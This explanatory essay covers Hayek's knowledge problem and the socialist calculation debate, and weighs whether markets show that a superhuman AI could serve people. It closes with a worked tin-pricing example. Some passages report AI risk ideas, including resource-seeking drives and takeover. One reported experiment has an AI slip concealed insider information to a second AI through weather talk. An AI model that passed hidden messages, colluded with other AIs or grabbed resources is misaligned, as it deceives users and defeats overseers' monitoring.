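# Hayek's knowledge problem and the claim that a superhuman optimizer can serve people

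## What problem did Hayek say prices solve?

The knowledge problem in economics is how a society can make good use of knowledge that no single person or office has in full. Its best-known statement is *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek in the *American Economic Review*. For example, a factory manager knows that one of her machines is idle, and a shipper two countries away knows that a vessel will sail half empty. Neither knows what the other knows, and no government ministry knows both facts. Hayek argued that market prices let such people act on what they know and still coordinate their plans.

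Hayek was arguing against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy under one plan. People have since also used his essay in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some AI optimists point to the market as a system that nobody fully understands but that still gives people much of what they want. They infer that an AI far beyond human understanding could do the same.

A superintelligence is a system that outperforms any human at a wide range of tasks, though people dispute whether a market counts as one. Optimization is the search for the option that scores highest on a stated measure, within stated limits. For example, a planner is optimizing when looking for the plan that makes national income grow fastest with a given number of workers and amount of steel. Alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour serves the goals or interests of the people it ought to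 serve. A system can optimize very well and still be badly aligned if those people don't care much about what it measures.

### The dispute over socialist planning

When the essay appeared, the debate over socialist planning was twenty-five years old, and Hayek had been taking part in it for about a decade. His mentor Ludwig von Mises had started it just after the First World War, when some socialists hoped to run an economy on physical quantities alone, without money. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) accepted that such planners could tell that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. He also accepted that consumer goods would still have rates of exchange, because citizens would go on swapping their rations. But he argued that capital goods, the machines and materials used to make other things, would have no prices if the state owned all of them,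 because nobody would buy or sell them.

Mises's example is a new railway. The line will make it cheaper to move some goods, but building it will use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. To decide whether to build it, and along which route, somebody has to weigh the savings against the costs, and nobody can subtract hours of labour from tonnes of iron. Money prices put them in a common unit. Without prices, the authority can still order the railway built, but only on a vague estimate, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the decision was a good one. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024), which takes Mises's side, reduces the argument to three steps: without private ownership of the means of production there is no market in them, without a market there are no prices that reflect their scarcity, and without such prices nobody can tell which of the many feasible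 projects are worth their cost.

Mises made an exception for an economy in which nothing ever changed. It could keep the arrangement the market had last reached, so it would need no calculation. He thought this case was purely theoretical, because economic conditions change all the time.

The best-known reply came in 1936 and 1937 from Oskar Lange, a Polish economist usually named alongside Abba Lerner. Earlier theorists had shown that one can describe a whole economy in balance as a system of simultaneous equations, with prices as the unknowns. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins had objected that nobody could in practice solve thousands of equations at once. Lange recalled some thirty years later that he had answered that nobody needed to. A planning board could start from any set of prices, raise the prices of goods in shortage, lower the prices of goods in surplus, and repeat.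 State managers would treat the board's prices like market prices. According to Bowles's summary in *Frederick Hayek’s economy of knowledge*, Lerner and others added that prices are implicit in any optimizing problem, whether or not a market exists.

Lange had simply assumed that the trial and error would settle down, and he later conceded that in real markets it might not. Mises had already rejected a similar scheme in 1920. He argued that when a state coal trust supplies a state iron trust, no real price can form, because neither owns what it trades. Most economists still found the socialists more convincing. Adaman and Devine write in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* that by the early 1940s, the standard account was that the socialists had refuted the Austrians. Even Joseph Schumpeter, a firm opponent of socialism, wrote in 1942 that of course it could work.

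(Opinion swung back much later. Robert Heilbroner, an American economist who had learned as a student in the 1930s that Lange had won, announced in 1990 that Mises had been right, and Boettke and colleagues quote him on the "grotesque misallocations" of Soviet pricing. Soviet planners never ran Lange's scheme, though, so their record bears on it only indirectly.)

Hayek first answered the market socialists in *Socialist Calculation* (1940). He treated two older ideas, calculation in physical units and a board that computes all values, as already rejected, which left Lange's proposal. His reply stressed ownership and incentives, and Adaman and Devine judge that it made less impact than he might have expected. He made a different argument in a 1945 essay. David Henderson, who taught the essay for two decades, explains on Econlib that even if everyone in a planned economy worked as hard and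 as honestly as one could wish, the planners would still lack the information they needed.

### Why no planner has the data

Hayek begins the 1945 essay by conceding that if we had all the relevant information, knew everyone's preferences and knew every available resource, the problem of finding the best use of those resources would be "purely one of logic". It would be an optimization problem, and economists had already worked out that in a solution, the rate at which one resource can stand in for another must be the same in all their uses. Otherwise, a swap could make both users better off. Suppose a tonne of copper is worth two tonnes of aluminium to one factory and four to another. If the first factory trades a tonne of copper to the second for three tonnes of aluminium, both gain.

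Hayek argued that society does not face that problem, because no one ever has all the data. They exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the heads of separate people. These pieces concern ends as well as means, since only the individuals themselves know how much they want one thing compared with another. Economists therefore have to explain how people who each know a little reach a tolerable answer together. Proving that the facts would determine the answer if one mind had them all does not explain this.

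This objection is stronger against the equations than against Lange, whose board never needed all the data and only had to notice shortages and surpluses. Hayek's case against Lange depends mostly on his next point, about the kind of knowledge involved and how quickly it goes out of date.

Hayek grants that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, by which he means knowledge of general rules. But much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances of time and place. His examples are the shipper who earns a living filling empty holds on tramp steamers, the estate agent who knows about little except temporary opportunities, and the trader who profits from price differences between towns. Economists now call this local knowledge, though Henderson points out on Econlib that Hayek never used the term. Nearly everyone has some of it that nobody else has, and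 society benefits only if that person makes the decisions that depend on it or takes an active part in them.

Hayek argued that people on the spot cannot pass on everything they know to a central office through statistics. To produce a figure the office can use, somebody has to lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details, and a particular decision may depend on exactly those details. A national total for roof tiles doesn't help the manager of a factory with a leaking roof, who needs to know which nearby dealer has the right tiles this week. Finer statistics would lose less, so better data collection weakens this part of the case, though whether a powerful AI could collect enough is a separate question.

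Change makes reporting harder still. Hayek writes that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". While things go on as expected, nobody needs a new plan. He thinks economists overlook how much adjustment goes on because they look at totals, which barely move from month to month. The totals hold steady because people keep making small corrections, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in the same day. Managers spend much of their energy keeping costs from rising, and two firms with the same equipment can have very different costs. A plan based on last month's reports would miss most of these adjustments.

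### The price as a summary

If conditions change quickly and the relevant knowledge is local, the person on the spot has to make the decisions. That solves only half the problem, because this person knows little about the rest of the economy, where almost anything that happens might affect what he should do.

Hayek argues that a producer can ignore nearly all of what happens elsewhere in the economy. A manufacturer doesn't need to know why canvas bags have become scarcer than paper ones, only how much harder they are to get than the alternatives. Hayek argues that even a single mind with complete information would work this way. It would give each resource a number representing its importance given everything else, then use those numbers to adjust a few quantities at a time rather than recompute the entire economy after every small change. In an economy of many minds, market prices are those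 numbers, and Hayek compares the producer who follows them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

Hayek illustrates this with tin. Suppose the price of tin rises because a new use for it has turned up somewhere in the world or because a source of supply has gone. His point is that it does not matter which. Users economize on tin, most of them without ever learning why. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer, so people economize on those too, and on the substitutes for the substitutes. Only a handful of people need to know about the original change for tens of thousands to adjust in the right direction.

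Prices also give people a reason to economize. Bowles, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a price as both a message and a motivation. A ministry could announce that tin was scarce, but a higher price also makes the scarcity expensive to ignore.

Hayek expects the adjustments to fall short of the ideal of economic theory, and he notes that the system works less well as prices become rigid. Bowles, who is more sceptical, writes that later economists took the scarcity of information seriously and showed that owners and managers of private firms face the same problem as Hayek's planner, because an employer cannot see how hard an employee works and no contract covers everything that matters to both sides. He concludes that the essay brilliantly explains how markets might harness self-interest for the common good, and also why it would be a mistake to think that they do so in an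 economy of large firms facing planetary limits.

### Beyond the control of any one mind

The passage after the tin example matters most for the later argument about AI. Hayek calls the price system a marvel, and says he chose the word to shock readers out of their complacency. He thinks people would have acclaimed it as one of the greatest triumphs of the human mind if somebody had designed it. But nobody did, and the people who follow prices usually do not know why they end up doing what they do. Critics cited these features as reasons for conscious direction, but Hayek thought they were the system's whole advantage. He describes the problem as how to extend our use of resources "beyond the span of the control of any one mind", which a system that some mind had to supervise could not do.

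Hayek saw the same pattern in language and most of our cultural inheritance. People constantly rely on rules and symbols they do not understand, which let them use knowledge they do not have themselves. If he is right, "nobody understands how it works" is not a decisive objection to a system that serves people.

Hayek's own conclusion was narrower. He argued against putting any single mind in charge, and in his account the knowledge stays with ordinary people, who use it in pursuits they choose themselves. He claimed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept this freedom. He added that if people had not stumbled on prices, they might have developed an altogether different civilization, perhaps something like the state of the termites.

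### Competition as a way of finding things out

In a 1968 lecture at Kiel, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), Hayek described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or at least unused. This corrected an impression the 1945 essay can leave, that the knowledge already exists in pieces and prices merely pass it around. If anyone really had the data that economic theory takes for granted, competition would be a wasteful way of adjusting to them, just as a race would be pointless if everyone knew the winner in advance. Producers and buyers find out by competing which goods are scarce, and even which things count as goods at all.

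Witt's *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) divides Hayek's case for markets into two claims: competition uses the knowledge dispersed through society, and it creates new knowledge through innovation. Craft beer, an example offered by a reader of Henderson's article on Econlib, illustrates the second claim. The reader suggests that no calculating machine could have determined beforehand that drinkers would like very hoppy beers. Home brewers made what they liked, farmers experimented with new varieties of hops, and both learned from the market that they were right.

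In the lecture, Hayek also says that a person could not recite much of her skill in detail or report it to a government agency, because it is largely an ability to spot certain conditions when they turn up. She can use it well only once she has learned from the market what people want and how urgently. This is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words or data. It is a stronger obstacle to planning than the half-empty ship, because the shipper could in principle telephone the ministry about the empty space, whereas the skilled person has nothing to report until the occasion arises.

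Hayek admits that these claims mostly cannot be checked. If nobody knows in advance which facts competition will uncover, nobody can measure how many it missed. One can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not, and he thought the historical record emphatically favored competition. That comparison concerns the alternatives available in 1968. It does not show that markets come close to the best possible outcome, and Hayek says it is unfair to judge markets by that standard.

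Hayek even doubts that "the best possible outcome" has a clear meaning for a market. A firm or a household directs its means towards one ranking of ends, but a market has no such ranking. It serves the separate purposes of everyone who takes part, even when those purposes conflict, and it does not generally satisfy the ends most people consider more important first. Lange, by contrast, came to regard the market as a pre-electronic computing device that slowly works out an answer the data already determine. Hayek thinks the data do not exist until people compete, and that there is no single measure for scoring the answer.

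## How does this become an argument about superhuman intelligence?

Hayek was defending a system that already existed against people who wanted to replace it. The argument about AI takes his description of that system and treats it as a precedent for one that nobody has built yet. It starts from three premises:

1. Markets solve problems that no person could solve, such as dividing the world's tin among thousands of factories that each want it for something different.
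2. Nobody understands or directs the whole process.
3. The result still serves people tolerably well.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weak conclusion is that being superhuman and incomprehensible does not by itself make a system harmful. The strong conclusion is that we can expect superhuman AI to serve people.

If the premises are true, the weak conclusion follows, because one harmless example refutes the claim that every superhuman and incomprehensible system does harm. But the usual case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on that claim. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* summarizes the worry as being that superhuman AI systems would pursue goals of their own, that these goals would be bad for people, and that the systems could take control of the future. Not understanding an AI makes bad goals harder to notice, but it is only part of the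 problem.

Some people make the weak argument bolder by adding that markets improve themselves, since world output has grown exponentially, and are hard to align, since monopolies persist and sellers still know things that buyers don't. Humanity has survived centuries of markets, so they infer that a system can be superhuman, opaque, self-improving and hard to align without threatening human survival. This is still the weak conclusion, with more properties listed. It also depends on how powerful markets have been so far, and a more powerful system with the same faults might do more damage.

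The strong conclusion needs extra premises. A guide dog shows that an animal with sharp teeth can be safe to live with. It doesn't show that a wolf would be, because the dog owes its good behaviour to breeding and training that the wolf has not had. Whatever makes markets serve people might be missing from AI in the same way. To reach the strong conclusion, one has to add something like this:

4. Markets serve people because something ties what producers make to what people want.
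5. Superhuman AI will have the same tie, or another that works as well.

Hayek's account supplies a candidate for premise 4. People buy a product or refuse it, prices and profits change, and producers adjust what they make. This loop, called price feedback, works only if markets have certain features, such as buyers who can go elsewhere. A baker who sells bad bread then loses customers even if he doesn't care about their welfare. But premise 5 is a claim about AI, so evidence about markets cannot establish it.

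Collecting more examples doesn't let us avoid premise 5. Language (which Hayek mentioned), science and the common law are all very useful, though nobody designed them as a whole. But they all run on people, so we can't infer from them whether a superhuman system without people in it would behave the same way. Evolution is closer to that case, and it is less reassuring. It has produced eyes and immune systems that no engineer could match, but it has also produced malaria, because nothing ties evolution to what people want.

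### Civilization as an aligned superintelligence

Mark S. Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann work out the idea in detail in Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a book about voluntary cooperation. (Miller presented the idea in a talk, *Civilization as relevant superintelligence* (2018), and Duettmann published a simplified version of the book on the forum LessWrong as *Gaming the Future* (2024).) The three write about civilization as a whole, meaning people and institutions making requests of one another, but they mainly use trade to model how it works.

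They claim that civilization is already a superintelligence aligned with human interests. They call it superintelligent because it combines its members' intelligence into a greater ability to solve problems. They call it aligned because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation, which leads to interactions that are "better for each player by their own standards". If a farmer sells wheat to a miller and either could have refused, both must prefer the trade to no trade, so nobody has to decide whose standards are right.

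This matters to them because they doubt that anyone can write down the right values for an AI in charge of the world. Philosophers have always disagreed about values, and values that suit humans may not suit other intelligent beings. A framework for trade avoids the problem because the people in it don't have to agree on a single goal. They add in a footnote that civilization has no utility function, meaning no single scale on which it ranks outcomes, and that its safety depends partly on not having one. Hayek had said much the same about markets in his 1968 lecture.

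They write that nobody needs to worry about the goals of future AIs as long as those AIs pursue them in a "voluntary multipolar world", a world with many powers in which none can coerce the rest. They accept the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's prediction that almost any advanced AI will try to survive and acquire resources. They think these drives are harmless if an AI can get resources only by offering something in return, but not if it can simply take them.

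Miller, Peterson and Duettmann therefore do not draw the strong conclusion. They argue that AI would serve people if it had no better way to achieve its goals, and most of their chapter is about how to maintain that condition. They want computers that even a very intelligent attacker can't break into, and physical machines positioned to keep each other in check. Their model is the US Constitution, because its framers set institutions against one another and aimed to prevent tyranny rather than to find the perfect government. They oppose building a single dominant AI, even a well-meaning one, because a rival country that believed such an AI was about to take over the world would have a reason to attack first, even if it was mistaken.

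The authors raise an awkward counterexample to their own argument. Humans have committed atrocities against animals, which the authors blame on the lack of any voluntary framework for dealings between species. A pig cannot refuse an offer or deal with someone else, so the market that serves the farmer and the butcher does nothing for the pig. The authors reply that people, unlike animals, have the chance to set up boundaries with AI in advance, because people are making it. That difference is real, but people would be safe only if the boundaries lasted after AI had become much more capable than the people who set them up.

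They also give a reason to doubt that AIs would keep each other in check. They describe an experiment in which De Witt and colleagues gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft and told it to keep this secret, but let it discuss the weather. When someone asked for advice on investing in Microsoft, the AI talked about clouds on the horizon. Human observers found the remark cryptic, but a second AI worked out the warning and gave investment advice to match. AIs that can pass hidden messages could cooperate against the people they are dealing with. In the book's last chapter, Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, the authors concede that AI risks a winner-take-all outcome. They also ask whether promoting particular safeguards departs from the undesigned order they praised at the start of the book.

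### The market as a form of intelligence

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) comes closer to the strong conclusion. He calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence", and cites Hayek's knowledge problem to explain why central planning fails. He adds that markets work even when people aren't well intentioned, and quotes Adam Smith on the butcher and the baker who feed us out of self-interest. This makes the market an attractive precedent for AI, because if selfish people can produce good results without meaning to, perhaps an AI's motives matter less than one might think.

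Andreessen calls the combination of markets and technology the "techno-capital machine", a term he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land, and insists that it serves people. He describes AI as a universal problem solver that will make this machine even more powerful. But he never argues from the behaviour of markets to the behaviour of superhuman AI. He treats AI as one more product of a system he already trusts, and asserts that all the machines work for us.

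He cites rising living standards as evidence that the system serves people, along with the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of new technology keep only about 2% of its economic value and the other 98% goes to the rest of society. This evidence supports premise 3 for past innovation, but it doesn't show who within society gets the 98%, or whether the split would be similar for a technology that could replace most human work.

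Andreessen's account of markets also gives a reason for caution. He attributes sellers' good behaviour to discipline, since a seller whose customers stay away has to change or go out of business. Without that discipline, he writes, "there is no limit to how crazy things can get". A company that sells access to an AI system faces some of this discipline because its customers can cancel, but a superhuman AI that did not need customers would face none.

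(Adam Thierer also invokes Hayek in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, published in September 2026, but he does so to liken government efforts to align AI to central planning, which is an argument against regulators rather than a prediction about how superhuman AI would behave.)

### Is a market superhuman at the things that matter?

Many people who worry about AI think it is an overstatement to call a human institution a "superintelligence." *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, summarizes the three kinds of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and is especially good at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can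 do things that other animals can't. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves even that label for systems much more powerful than any human group today.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences* compares the two task by task. It appeared on Arbital, an alignment wiki written mainly by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superhuman AI. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts at the same time. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have picked its best player and perhaps helped him a little, and the world champion would still have beaten him. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against "the World". Adding people doesn't speed up anyone's thinking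 or turn many ordinary strategists into one brilliant one.

That comparison concerns corporations, whereas the argument from Hayek is about markets, and the two differ in how accurately they predict. Arbital grants that the stock prices of large companies are efficient, which means roughly that nobody can predict their errors well enough to profit from them. The companies make obvious mistakes, and their share prices often fall right afterwards. So a market may be superhuman at valuing a company that is not superhuman at running itself.

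Neither is superhuman at finding the best means to an end. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* says that if companies were, a buyer could get the best nuclear plant design that humans can imagine just by paying a company for it under a good enough contract.

A defender of the weak conclusion can accept all of this. Markets still allocate resources across an economy better than any individual, and one such task is enough for the example to work. But the example is then a weaker guide to AI, because markets may be safe partly because they can't form a strategy against us, and a superhuman AI might be able to. The people inside a corporation also restrain it, since even a tobacco company consists entirely of humans who would balk at helping to destroy humanity. Its directors can go to prison, and it faces governments and rivals as clever as it is.

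Arbital contrasts this with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. Such an AI might think much faster than people, run many perfectly cooperative copies of itself and gain such a large lead that it never had to bargain with anyone. In a less extreme case, an AI that improved slowly among rivals of similar strength would be more like a corporation, which is the situation Miller, Peterson and Duettmann hope for.

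AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists, among its questions for further research, whether existing controls on institutions work by making groups less capable or would still work as a group became more intelligent. If laws restrain companies partly because companies are slow and clumsy, the same laws may not restrain something quick and competent.

### Superhuman but badly aligned

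Other critics accept the comparison between markets and superhuman AI but find it alarming. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a BuzzFeed essay that when people in Silicon Valley describe the AI they fear, which pursues one goal regardless of the harm, they are really describing capitalism. He thinks technology billionaires imagine that a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they run their own companies that way.

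Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that capitalism and a future AI would both be optimizers unlike a human mind, and that both could ignore much of what people value. Facebook's employees, for example, know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander rejected, however, using the resemblance to dismiss fears about AI. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, and nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. Some of his readers objected that Chiang had been writing about the dangers of capitalism and had made no real argument that AI was safe. Whether or not they were right, Alexander's complaint also applies to optimists, because a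 resemblance to markets can't show that AI will be benign.

Alexander (2014) had already explained more fully, in *Meditations on Moloch*, how competition goes wrong. He describes people who compete for one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice pull ahead, the others have to follow or lose, and eventually everyone has made it for no lasting advantage. Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* counts fourteen cases in Alexander's essay, including one about fishermen who can't get each other to use filters that would benefit them all.

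Suppose ten fish farms share a lake, and a filter costs each farm $300 a month. Every farm without a filter fouls the water, which costs each of the ten farms $50 a month. Whatever the others do, a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and adds only $50 to his own losses. So all ten switch off, and each loses $500 a month, $200 more than if they had all kept their filters running.

Every sale of fish in this example is voluntary and leaves both buyer and seller better off. The damage is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the sale and is not included in its price. This is a problem for Miller, Peterson and Duettmann because a system made up entirely of voluntary trades can still produce a result that everyone involved dislikes. The farmers could prevent the damage with an enforced agreement, but then the enforcement is part of what makes the market serve them.

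Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and people's ability to coordinate have kept such traps from destroying everything we value, and he argues that new technology will weaken all three. If he is right, the record behind premise 3 is weaker evidence about the future than it seems. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* is more hopeful. It argues that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. That may well be true of people. But if markets depend on the unselfish 5%, then they serve human interests partly because of the character of the people in them, and an AI would not acquire that character just by taking part in a market.

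Some of the disagreement over premise 3 comes from judging markets by different standards. Hayek compared markets with central planning, while Alexander compares them with what people would choose if they could reliably cooperate. Markets can do well by Hayek's standard and badly by Alexander's. A superhuman AI only as well aligned as a market might therefore be better than the alternatives its defenders have in mind and still sacrifice much that people care about.

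### Summaries of what people know

Critics and defenders of markets both tend to talk about them as if they wanted something. Alexander uses this language figuratively. Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* includes a passage in which he explains that thinking of the system as an agent is useful because it shows how far the system is from being one.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also reject the picture of AI as an alien mind. Farrell and Shalizi (2023) take the title *Behold the AI shoggoth* from an internet meme that compares large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to the shoggoths of an H. P. Lovecraft horror story, artificial servants that rebelled against their makers. They argue that language models are instead related to markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. On this view, all three are social technologies, which let people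 use what a great many others know or have written by reducing it to something simpler. The process is lossy, meaning that it discards detail that cannot be recovered from the result. For example, the price of tin does not show why tin is scarce, and a government form leaves out whatever its designers did not ask about.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, had made a similar comparison a year earlier in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022). He groups the three together because each reduces the world to narrow inputs and then looks for patterns in them. He thinks people resent being misunderstood by these systems more than they resent the systems' opacity. An automated telephone menu works well for callers whose problems its designers expected, and they don't care how it works, but callers with unusual problems are furious.

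Danzig's account supports the weak conclusion, because he finds that people readily accept markets they cannot understand. He even remarks that nobody would need markets if their workings were predictable. But he adds that people tolerate not understanding markets as users, not as overseers. Regulators make listed companies follow standard accounting rules and disclose their finances, and auditors, inspectors and judges deal with failures that markets don't correct. Premise 2 is therefore only partly true of real markets, because many people have the job of watching and correcting parts of the market even though nobody directs the whole.

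If markets and AI models are tools for processing information, there is less reason to worry that an AI might want to harm us. There is also less reason to take reassurance from markets, because whoever controls a tool decides how it is used. Danzig expects the most immediate problems to come from companies and governments using machine intelligence to extend the power they already have. The comparison also suits some AI systems better than others. A language model that answers a question is a lot like a very good library. An AI agent is less like one because it can pursue a goal through many steps, taking actions such as buying or negotiating on someone's behalf.

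One can also accept the family resemblance and still use the word "superintelligence". According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl told an audience in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. But he warned that digital systems become dangerous when people separate them from human participation, because they then lack the feedback that would keep them stable. In other words, Weyl thinks premise 5 is true only if people design AI to make it true.

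Danzig worries about how long that will take. People developed the controls on markets and bureaucracies over centuries, as those systems grew, and he expects machine intelligence to spread so quickly that people will have far less time.

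## How can a price carry knowledge that nobody holds in full?

The argument from markets to AI starts from the premise that markets solve problems no person could solve. Dividing tin among three factories is simple enough to do by hand, so we can check exactly what the price does.

### Dividing the tin

Suppose a canner, a solder maker and a toy maker all buy tin. Each knows what one more tonne would be worth to it, in thousands of dollars:

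| | First tonne | Second tonne | Third tonne | Fourth tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canner | 100 | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Solder maker | 70 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Toy maker | 50 | 40 | 25 | 15 |

The numbers fall along each row because a firm puts its first tonne to its most valuable use. They measure willingness to pay, the most money a buyer would give for something, which depends on wealth as well as need.

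Suppose seven tonnes of tin are for sale at a price of 35. The canner buys three, because a third tonne is worth 80 to it and a fourth only 20. The solder maker and the toy maker buy two each. Together the firms want exactly seven tonnes, so the market clears. The tin is then worth 490 to its users, the most any division could achieve, because the firms have bought the seven tonnes with the highest values in the table.

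Now a mine closes and only four tonnes are left. At a price of 35 the firms still want seven, so sellers can charge more. The toy maker gives up its second tonne at 45 and its first at 55. At 65 the solder maker gives up its second tonne, and the market clears again, with three tonnes for the canner, one for the solder maker and none for the toy maker. The total value is 340, which is again the most that four tonnes can provide.

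A planner who had not seen the lists might cut each firm by one tonne, which seems fair. The canner would get two tonnes and the others one each, for a total of 310. Moving the toy maker's tonne to the canner would add 30, because it is worth 50 to the toy maker and 80 to the canner. The canner could offer the toy maker 65 for that tonne, and both would gain. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain from a change unless somebody else loses, so the equal cut is not Pareto efficient.

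Each firm needed only the price and its own list to respond correctly. The canner didn't have to know that anyone makes toys out of tin, or that a mine had closed. Suppose instead the mine had stayed open and an electronics firm had turned up, willing to pay 200, 190 and 180 for its first, second and third tonnes. A price of 65 would again clear the market, and the original three firms would buy the same amounts as they did after the mine closed. This is why Hayek thought it so significant that tin users don't need to know which event has made tin scarce.

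The price of 65 does not appear on anyone's list. Any price between 60 and 70 would have worked, because 70 is the value of the least valuable tonne still in use and 60 is the value of the most valuable tonne that somebody has to do without. The price marks the boundary between them, which depends on all three lists, though nobody has seen all three.

The price leaves out almost everything else. It would be the same whether the canner's first tonne was worth 100 or 1,000. So prices are a good guide to small changes and a poorer guide to large ones. If the tin ran out, someone who judged the loss by the market price would estimate it at 260, but the firms would lose 340.

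### Why no other division does better

Anyone can pick out the highest numbers from three short lists, but in a whole economy the lists change whenever other prices do. A canner, for example, will pay less for tin if glass jars become cheap. Economists therefore rely on a general result, the first welfare theorem. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone has chosen what suits them best and supply equals demand for every good. According to the theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if certain assumptions hold.

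*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves a version of the theorem just by adding up inequalities, and the same method works for the tin. At 65 a tonne, the canner pays 195 for tin worth 270 to it and comes out 75 ahead. The solder maker comes out 5 ahead and the toy maker breaks even, so the combined gain is 80. Each firm has chosen the quantity that leaves it furthest ahead at that price, so no other division of the tin could give them a larger combined gain. Under the equal cut, for example, the firms would be 60 ahead, 5 ahead and 15 behind, for a combined gain of 50. Any division of the four tonnes costs the firms 260 in total, so a division with a smaller combined gain must also have a smaller combined value. Nobody has to see the whole table to work this out.

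The general proof doesn't need to add up different people's gains in money. Suppose somebody proposes a new allocation that at least one person prefers and that leaves nobody worse off. Anyone who prefers her new bundle of goods could not have afforded it at the equilibrium prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they had to spend, since otherwise they could have bought it and used the change to get something even better. Added together, the new bundles cost more than all the economy's resources are worth at those prices. But people would have to make the new bundles out of those same resources, so the proposal is impossible. (If the economy includes production, the proof also uses the fact that firms have already chosen their most profitable plans, so no other plan could yield goods worth more.)

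The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone takes prices as given. A mine owner who controls most of the tin can do better by holding some back.
- Everything people care about has a price. When one fish farm fouls a lake, what the other farmers buy and sell is no longer all that matters to them.
- People know what they are buying and what it is worth to them.
- Everyone always wants more of something, so nobody leaves money unspent.
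- All trades take place at the equilibrium prices.

Bowles thinks the second assumption fails much more often than the example of pollution suggests. He treats whatever is left out of employment and loan contracts as an external effect, like pollution, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Even when all the theorem's assumptions hold, Pareto efficiency is a modest standard. It means only that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If one person owned everything and wanted to keep it, that would be Pareto efficient, so the theorem can't show that a market serves most people well.

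### How little anyone has to say

Hayek admired how little each person needs to know in a market, but he had no way to measure it. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who had studied with him in London, later developed a way to do so. *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (Albrecht, 2023) explains it with an imaginary oracle who knows everything and must convince an ignorant outsider that an allocation is efficient. In the tin example, the oracle would announce a price of 65 and purchases of three, one and zero tonnes. Each firm would compare the announcement with its own list and accept or object. If all three accepted, the outsider would know that the allocation was efficient without seeing any of the lists.

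Hurwicz's measure counts the separate figures the oracle has to announce. Here there are three, the price and two of the quantities, because the last quantity follows from the total. The lists contain twelve figures. In an economy with a thousand people and a hundred goods, the count is 99,000, and each person has to check only the prices and her own purchases and sales. Describing everyone's preferences in full would take vastly more figures, because each person would have to rank every combination of goods she might have.

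Mount and Reiter proved in 1974 that no method can verify efficient allocations with a smaller message than competitive prices need. Jordan proved in 1982 that competitive prices are the only method with a message this small that leaves nobody worse off than if they had refused to take part. Nisan and Segal point out that these results apply to "convex" economies, in which, roughly, goods are divisible and people like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two. The proofs also rule out encodings such as packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 35 and 65 become 3655, because a small error in the message could then completely change its meaning.

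These theorems support Hayek's claim about the economy of knowledge, and Albrecht concludes that neither supercomputers nor AI can change the comparison. He is right about the size of the messages. But a planner with a fast network might not mind sending more than the minimum, and Lange's planning board would have sent the same prices as a market. So the theorems support using prices but don't settle who should set them. Albrecht replies that a planner who can at best copy the market adds only another person who might abuse the position. He also thinks Hayek's deeper point was about tacit knowledge. The theorems assume everyone knows exactly what they would pay, but nobody could have told a planner what the iPhone would be worth before somebody imagined it.

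An oracle that already knows the answer may be able to prove it in a few numbers, but the proof doesn't show how to find the answer without an oracle.

### Goods that people want only in combination

Nisan and Segal extended the theory to indivisible goods and to every possible way of communicating. They proved that any exchange of messages that finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it. This holds even if everyone is honest, so incentives aren't the only reason prices are needed.

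Suppose each firm knows only its own list, and the firms have talked long enough to be certain that the canner's third tonne of tin should not go to the toy maker. They must have ruled out every case in which the toy maker would gain more from the tonne than the canner would lose. So the lowest value the tonne could still have for the canner must be at least as high as the highest value it could still have for the toy maker. Even if nobody mentioned money, the firms have found a price for that tonne, because the canner would pay any amount between those two values and the toy maker would not pay more.

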